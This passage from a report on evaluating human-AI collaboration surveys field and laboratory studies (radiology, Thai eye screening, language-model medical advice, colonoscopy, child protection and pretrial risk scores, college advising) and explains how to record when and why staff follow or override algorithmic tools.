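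The same tool prompted many more detections than this. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though a second reader might have caught some of these anyway. The experiments seem to have predicted how radiologists respond to AI mistakes, but not the overall effect on screening, because experimenters deliberately included far more mistakes than would occur in a screening programme.

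Short experiments also miss changes in how much doctors rely on an algorithm. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

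The early rejections fit Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. The later fall in rejections may have occurred because radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking it so closely. Patient deaths did not change, but deaths are too crude a measure to show which explanation is correct. To find out, an evaluator would need an independent reading of a sample of the disputed scans.

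### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Laboratory tests can also fail to predict whether a tool will get usable data. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. They sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. A Google system identified the disease with more than 90 percent accuracy in tests and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

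For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The research took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The main difficulty was that the system accepted only photographs above a certain quality, which the clinics could not always produce.

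Poor lighting spoiled some photographs, and slow internet connections delayed results. A patient whose photograph the system rejected might have to travel to a specialist, even if a person could have judged the eye healthy from the same picture. Rejecting low-quality photographs protected the system's accuracy but left nurses and patients to deal with the difficult cases.

An accuracy figure for readable photographs leaves out this problem. In an invented example, 100 patients have serious eye disease. The system rejects the photographs of 20 and refers them to a hospital, and it correctly detects the disease in 72 of the other 80, an accuracy of 90 percent. If half of the patients it refers cannot make the journey, only 46 of the 100 reach a specialist. A test on stored photographs would have given the 90 percent figure, especially if the researchers had removed the unreadable ones first.

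Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports a study in which 42.5 percent of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5 percent from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the Google system's accuracy in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Their study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients and found the system 94.7 percent accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The programme referred 31.5 percent of patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

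The laboratory results therefore predicted how well the system would recognise the disease, but not how smoothly a clinic could use it, because testing on stored photographs did not require anyone to find a darkened room, wait for an upload or pay a bus fare. Observing the nurses revealed these problems, which a trial that measured only accuracy would have missed.

### Patients and doctors using language models

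With a language model, the user also has to describe the case, and may do so badly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

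Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Finally, they replaced the participants with another language model, which simulated the patients and could consult the model being tested.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
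|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right action about as often as people in the control group, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. Their results were therefore disappointing compared with the control group's, as well as with the models' own scores.

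The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below the 95 percent they reached when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average and only about a third were right, so participants had to choose among them, and did little better than chance.

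The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model's advice was emergency care for one and lying down in a dark room for the other.

The simulated patients were poor substitutes for people. They scored higher, and an evaluator could not correct for this by subtracting a constant, because the gap varied by scenario. How well simulated patients did in a scenario was only weakly related to how often people chose the right action in it, and was unrelated to how often people named a relevant condition. A developer who used simulated patients to find the most dangerous scenarios would have picked the wrong ones.

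Bean and colleagues' experiment is a laboratory study, since nobody was ill. People with real symptoms can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The participants used models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help their users more or only widen the gap between how well the model does alone and how well people do with it. In the experiment, neither a model's own score nor a simulation predicted how well people would do with the model, so the study gives no reason to expect either to predict results with real patients.

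Doctors have also had trouble using AI advice in experiments. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians assessed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In another trial, 44 physicians reasoned less accurately when the model's advice contained deliberate errors, even though they had completed 20 hours of AI training. Every participant had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

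In a more encouraging field study, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when a language model checked their notes during visits. Physicians judged the errors from the records, so better note-taking could explain part of the improvement. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes.

The experiment with written cases did not predict this result, and the workflow is again a likely reason. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' experiment had to decide when to consult the model and what to ask it. The Kenyan software read the notes clinicians were already writing and alerted them to possible mistakes, even if they had not suspected that anything was wrong. The two studies also used different measures and kinds of patient, so the comparison cannot show how much the workflow contributed.

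### Detection after the AI is switched off

Doctors who work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

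The software helps while it is on. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, the detection rate was 54.8 percent with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In another with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 and 20.3 percent.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of examinations done without AI, using records from four Polish centres that had introduced the software into routine work. As Sánchez recounts, they compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out all 1,443 examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

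The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The decline may have had another cause, such as a change in the season or the kinds of patients between the two periods. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it is almost exactly the interval that results from treating the 1,443 examinations as independent, even though only 19 people performed them.

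Even if the fall is real, it may not reflect a loss of skill. A doctor used to the software might search less patiently without it, but still recognise an adenoma as well as before. A reminder or a few weeks' practice could correct this, whereas lost skill might need retraining. The study has only three months of records from after the software was introduced, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

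Green and Chen's laboratory results would have suggested the opposite, since their participants, who were beginners, made better first guesses after working with an algorithm. The Polish doctors already knew their job, so they had less to learn from the software and more skill to lose. Their work also depends on sustained attention, which a short prediction task hardly tests.

To measure Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, the change in unaided performance after using a tool, researchers need a comparison group of colleagues who work without the tool over the same months. Testing the doctors on recorded colonoscopies would be safer for patients, but it would show only whether they still recognise an adenoma on screen, not whether they would have pointed the camera at it.

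## Recording how staff use the tool

If a trial finds that a tool made little difference, the outcomes alone don't show why. The tool may have been wrong, staff may not have looked at it, they may have distrusted its advice, or they may already have been making the decisions it recommended.

Suppose a child protection office shows its teams the score for 200 high-scoring referrals. The teams investigate only 3 percentage points more of them than teams without the score do. A record of each meeting could break down the 200 referrals like this (the numbers are invented):

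| What happened | Referrals |
|---|---|
| Nobody opened the score | 60 |
| The team opened it, but had already decided to investigate | 100 |
| The team opened it, disagreed and closed the referral | 34 |
| The team opened it and changed its decision to investigate | 6 |

The 34 disagreements matter more than the 60 unopened scores. If teams had opened those scores and responded as they did to the other 140, they would have changed only two or three more decisions. To find out who was right in the 34 disagreements, the office needs the teams' reasons as well as the later outcomes.

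### Whether anyone saw the score

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 in a county whose software could display a child protection score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When the score was available, teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk referrals, but the effect faded over time. This comparison measures the effect of having the score available, whether or not a team opened it. The effect could have faded because teams stopped opening the score or because they still opened it but paid less attention to it. A log of when each team opened the score would help distinguish between these explanations.

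An office should also record why a score is missing. In Douglas County, the software calculated scores once a day and produced none for referrals that arrived after 5 pm. An analyst who didn't know this might think that teams had ignored the tool.

Missing scores can also harm defendants. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk tools and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial score requires an interview in jail. Some pretrial officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had refused interviews, to avoid having to arrange them. A public defender told Riley that a note about lack of cooperation counts against the defendant in court.

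### Transcripts from Douglas County

The Douglas County trial found only slight changes in investigations, but it produced an unusually detailed record of how staff used a score. Soon after the tool's launch, the county filmed 52 team meetings for Eiermann and colleagues. Eleven recordings failed to save properly, which left 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. Research assistants transcribed the meetings and timed each stage.

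Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral on average, although some took 1 minute and others 40. The caseworkers looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, so the transcripts contain their first view as well as their final decision.

When the score matched the team's first view, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score.

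Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated the caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and an 8 didn't help a team that was unsure about a complex referral. The display may be part of the reason. The teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20, and an 8 looks close to the middle of that scale. But the screen also showed the chance of removal from home within two years, which was less than 5 percent for children who scored below 9 and 35 percent for those who scored 20.

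When a score differed from the team's judgment, caseworkers usually explained the difference away by saying that the tool relied too much on the family's past, gave too much weight to particular problems such as alcohol, or lacked context. They were partly right, since the score could not reflect an injury described in the new report. But they also attributed scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by checking each stated reason against the list of inputs.

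Only two decisions changed in response to a high score, both from closing the referral to investigating. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After a score of 16, a caseworker returned to some unexplained cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the other, the team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because another referral about the child was already open. After seeing a score of 20, it contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. A rate of two changes in 207 referrals would understate how often the score changed decisions, because some of those referrals went to teams that could not see it.

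Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated more often when scores were higher, and found no significant association. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts. The margin of error is wide, so for a score 10 points higher, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high. Even an association would not have proved that the score influenced teams, since a team that never saw it might investigate because of the same facts that raised the score.

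### What call screeners said and what they did

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County and watched most of them at work. By then the county had been using its tool for about five years.

One call screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation they made. While being observed, the same screener saw a high score and switched from closing a referral to investigating it, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. Researchers relying only on an interview would have missed the score's influence, and with only a log they could have mistaken the change for trust in the tool.

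The workers knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the mandatory label. Some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement because they were afraid of overriding too often. They also thought they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they no longer expected their feedback to make a difference. Someone reading the county's decision records could not tell this resignation from growing trust.

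The county required a written reason for overriding the mandatory label, but workers found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Reasons that people write only to complete a required field are poor evidence of why they disagreed with the label.

Researchers who watched call screeners at work found better reasons for disagreeing with the tool. Screeners knew, for instance, that a father listed in the file was in jail and had no contact with the child, or that a long series of reports came from two parents in a custody dispute. Such knowledge may help explain how workers coped with the technical fault in the tool's early scores. The tool also predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while many workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now.

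Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combined interviews at the same office with its decision records. They calculated that if the office had followed the score alone, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been wider than it was under the workers' actual decisions. The records could not show why, but the workers said they judged each referral as a whole and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. This explanation is plausible, but the decisions dated from 2016 to 2018 and the county changed the model in November 2018, so the workers may have been describing habits they formed with the later version.

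### Overrides that leave no trace

Staff can also override a tool by changing what goes into it. Riley found that many pretrial workers did things they understood would shift a score or recommendation. Even an honest entry can require judgement. Virginia's form counts a defendant as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer thought the point was whether the person's time had some structure, and did not care whether they paid tax on the income. A stricter officer might not count the same job.

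In Allegheny County, workers learned about the tool by running it with and without a particular family member and comparing the scores. One worker avoided listing too many allegations if they thought this would raise the score unfairly. The county had told workers little about the model to prevent such manipulation, but they experimented anyway.

An office has to save every version of the inputs and the score, with the time, to detect these changes. If a worker sees a 17, edits the allegations and gets a 14, but the office keeps only the last version, the worker seems to have agreed with a moderate score. New information may also arrive during a call, so a second run does not prove manipulation. One Allegheny supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

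Written notes provide another check on how staff use a tool. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared caseworkers' notes with their entries in the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a tool that more than 30 American states have adopted. The notes and entries often differed on a family's risk. Evaluators can use these mismatches to choose which files to examine, though a mismatch alone doesn't show which record is right.

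### College advisers' notes

Researchers also need to explain why a trial succeeded. Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 new students to standard advising or to a programme that combined software alerts about at-risk students, regular reviews of degree plans, and specially trained advisers. After four years, students in the programme had earned six more credits on average, and their grade averages were 0.16 points higher. These results do not show how much of the gain came from the software and how much from the advisers.

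In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in the advisers' logs. Five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings by ticking what they had done on a list of 20 actions, and they added 1,888 optional comments.

The researchers paired students with nearly the same recorded background, such as school grades and test scores. If an action had no link to later results beyond those recorded facts, swapping the two students' actions should make no systematic difference. They made many random sets of swaps and checked whether the link was stronger in the real data than in almost all the swapped versions.

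Five of the 20 types of action passed this test. These five made up 67 percent of all the actions in the analysis, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of what advisers did plausibly drew on knowledge the algorithm lacked. This estimate is generous because it counts every instance of a type that passed.

The test also cannot show that the advice helped. Suppose students who made a degree plan with their adviser went on to get better grades. The adviser may have known which students would benefit, or may have offered plans to students who would have done well anyway. The records can be identical in both cases. Schechtman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of actions and outcomes alone can identify expertise in choosing who would benefit.

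Three of the five actions, including asking a student to make an appointment, were associated with worse grades. The advisers' comments helped to narrow down the explanations. Their most common reason for asking was that the student had missed an appointment or never booked one, so they were apparently contacting students who were already in difficulty rather than doing harm.

The comments also cast doubt on one of the positive results. Students whose adviser recommended a timetable were more likely to return the next term, but some of them had asked for the timetable, presumably because they already planned to return.

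Some comments contained information that no algorithm was likely to have. One adviser, for example, chose classes close together for a student who could not walk far. Other information, such as a missed appointment, could easily be added to the model's data by the university. The comments may also be unrepresentative, since advisers wrote them for at most a little over a third of meetings. Because nobody had recorded the risk scores, the researchers could not tell when an adviser had departed from one.

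### Being watched and giving reasons

People may behave differently when researchers are watching. The Douglas County caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one remarked on them. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the cameras changed the caseworkers' behavior much, because the caseworkers did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their personal lives. The caseworkers could still have been more careful than usual to open the score last, as the rules required. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the software's logs from filmed and unfilmed meetings.

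The reasons staff give may be rationalisations. The Douglas County teams criticised the tool's reliance on the past only when they disagreed with the score, which suggests that some of them were defending a decision they had already made. Evaluators could ask for comments on a random sample of scores, including those the team agrees with. A team that really distrusts scores based on old reports should say so whether or not it agrees with the score.

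Interviews and observation usually cover few people and cases. Kawakami and colleagues saw call screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, which is enough to discover that a score can change a decision but not to estimate how often it does. If an observer sees no changes in 30 cases, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent. It is therefore better to use observation to find out what to count, and then to count it in the logs.

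Confidentiality makes the evidence harder to check. Under their agreement with Douglas County, the researchers cannot share the transcripts and must destroy the data when the agreement ends, so other researchers cannot reread what was said in the meetings. In Allegheny County, Kawakami and colleagues removed even the code numbers from some sensitive quotations so that coworkers could not identify the speaker. Before destroying any recordings, an evaluator should have two people classify them independently, and should keep the anonymous counts.

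### A record sheet for one case

This sheet follows one invented referral to a child protection team:

| Item | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Case and trial group | Referral 412, score available | Software |
| First score and model version | 17 out of 20, version 2 | Software |
| First view | Close, fairly confident, 9:10 | Team |
| Score opened | 9:12 | Software |
| Inputs changed afterwards | Stepfather added at 9:15, score rose to 18 | Software |
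| Final decision | Close, 9:19 | Software |
| Reason for departing from the score | All four earlier reports came from one parent during a custody dispute | Team |
| Information the algorithm lacked | The school nurse saw the child yesterday and had no concerns | Team |
| Follow-up | Hospital visits and new reports within six months | Evaluator |

The team saw the score, which was not redundant because it contradicted their first view. They then spent seven minutes on the case, so they probably did not dismiss the score without considering it. The evaluator can check in the files who made the four earlier reports and whether the algorithm counts earlier reports.

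The evaluator needs many cases to judge the teams' decisions, because one child staying safe does not prove the team right. If the office closes 200 high-scoring referrals because of custody disputes, the evaluator can compare those children's rate of later injury with the rate among children whose low-scoring referrals it closed. If the first rate is much higher, the teams are probably giving too much weight to the disputes, even if their notes sound convincing.

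The sheet has to be short. If a team spends 12 minutes on a referral, a two-minute sheet adds a sixth to its workload, so the software should fill in whatever it can. Green and Chen's experiments showed that asking people for an initial view can change how they decide. Unless the office plans to require this step permanently, it should ask for an initial view only in a random sample of cases, and do the same in the comparison group. It should also keep individual sheets away from managers who assess staff, or workers will give the reasons they think their managers want.
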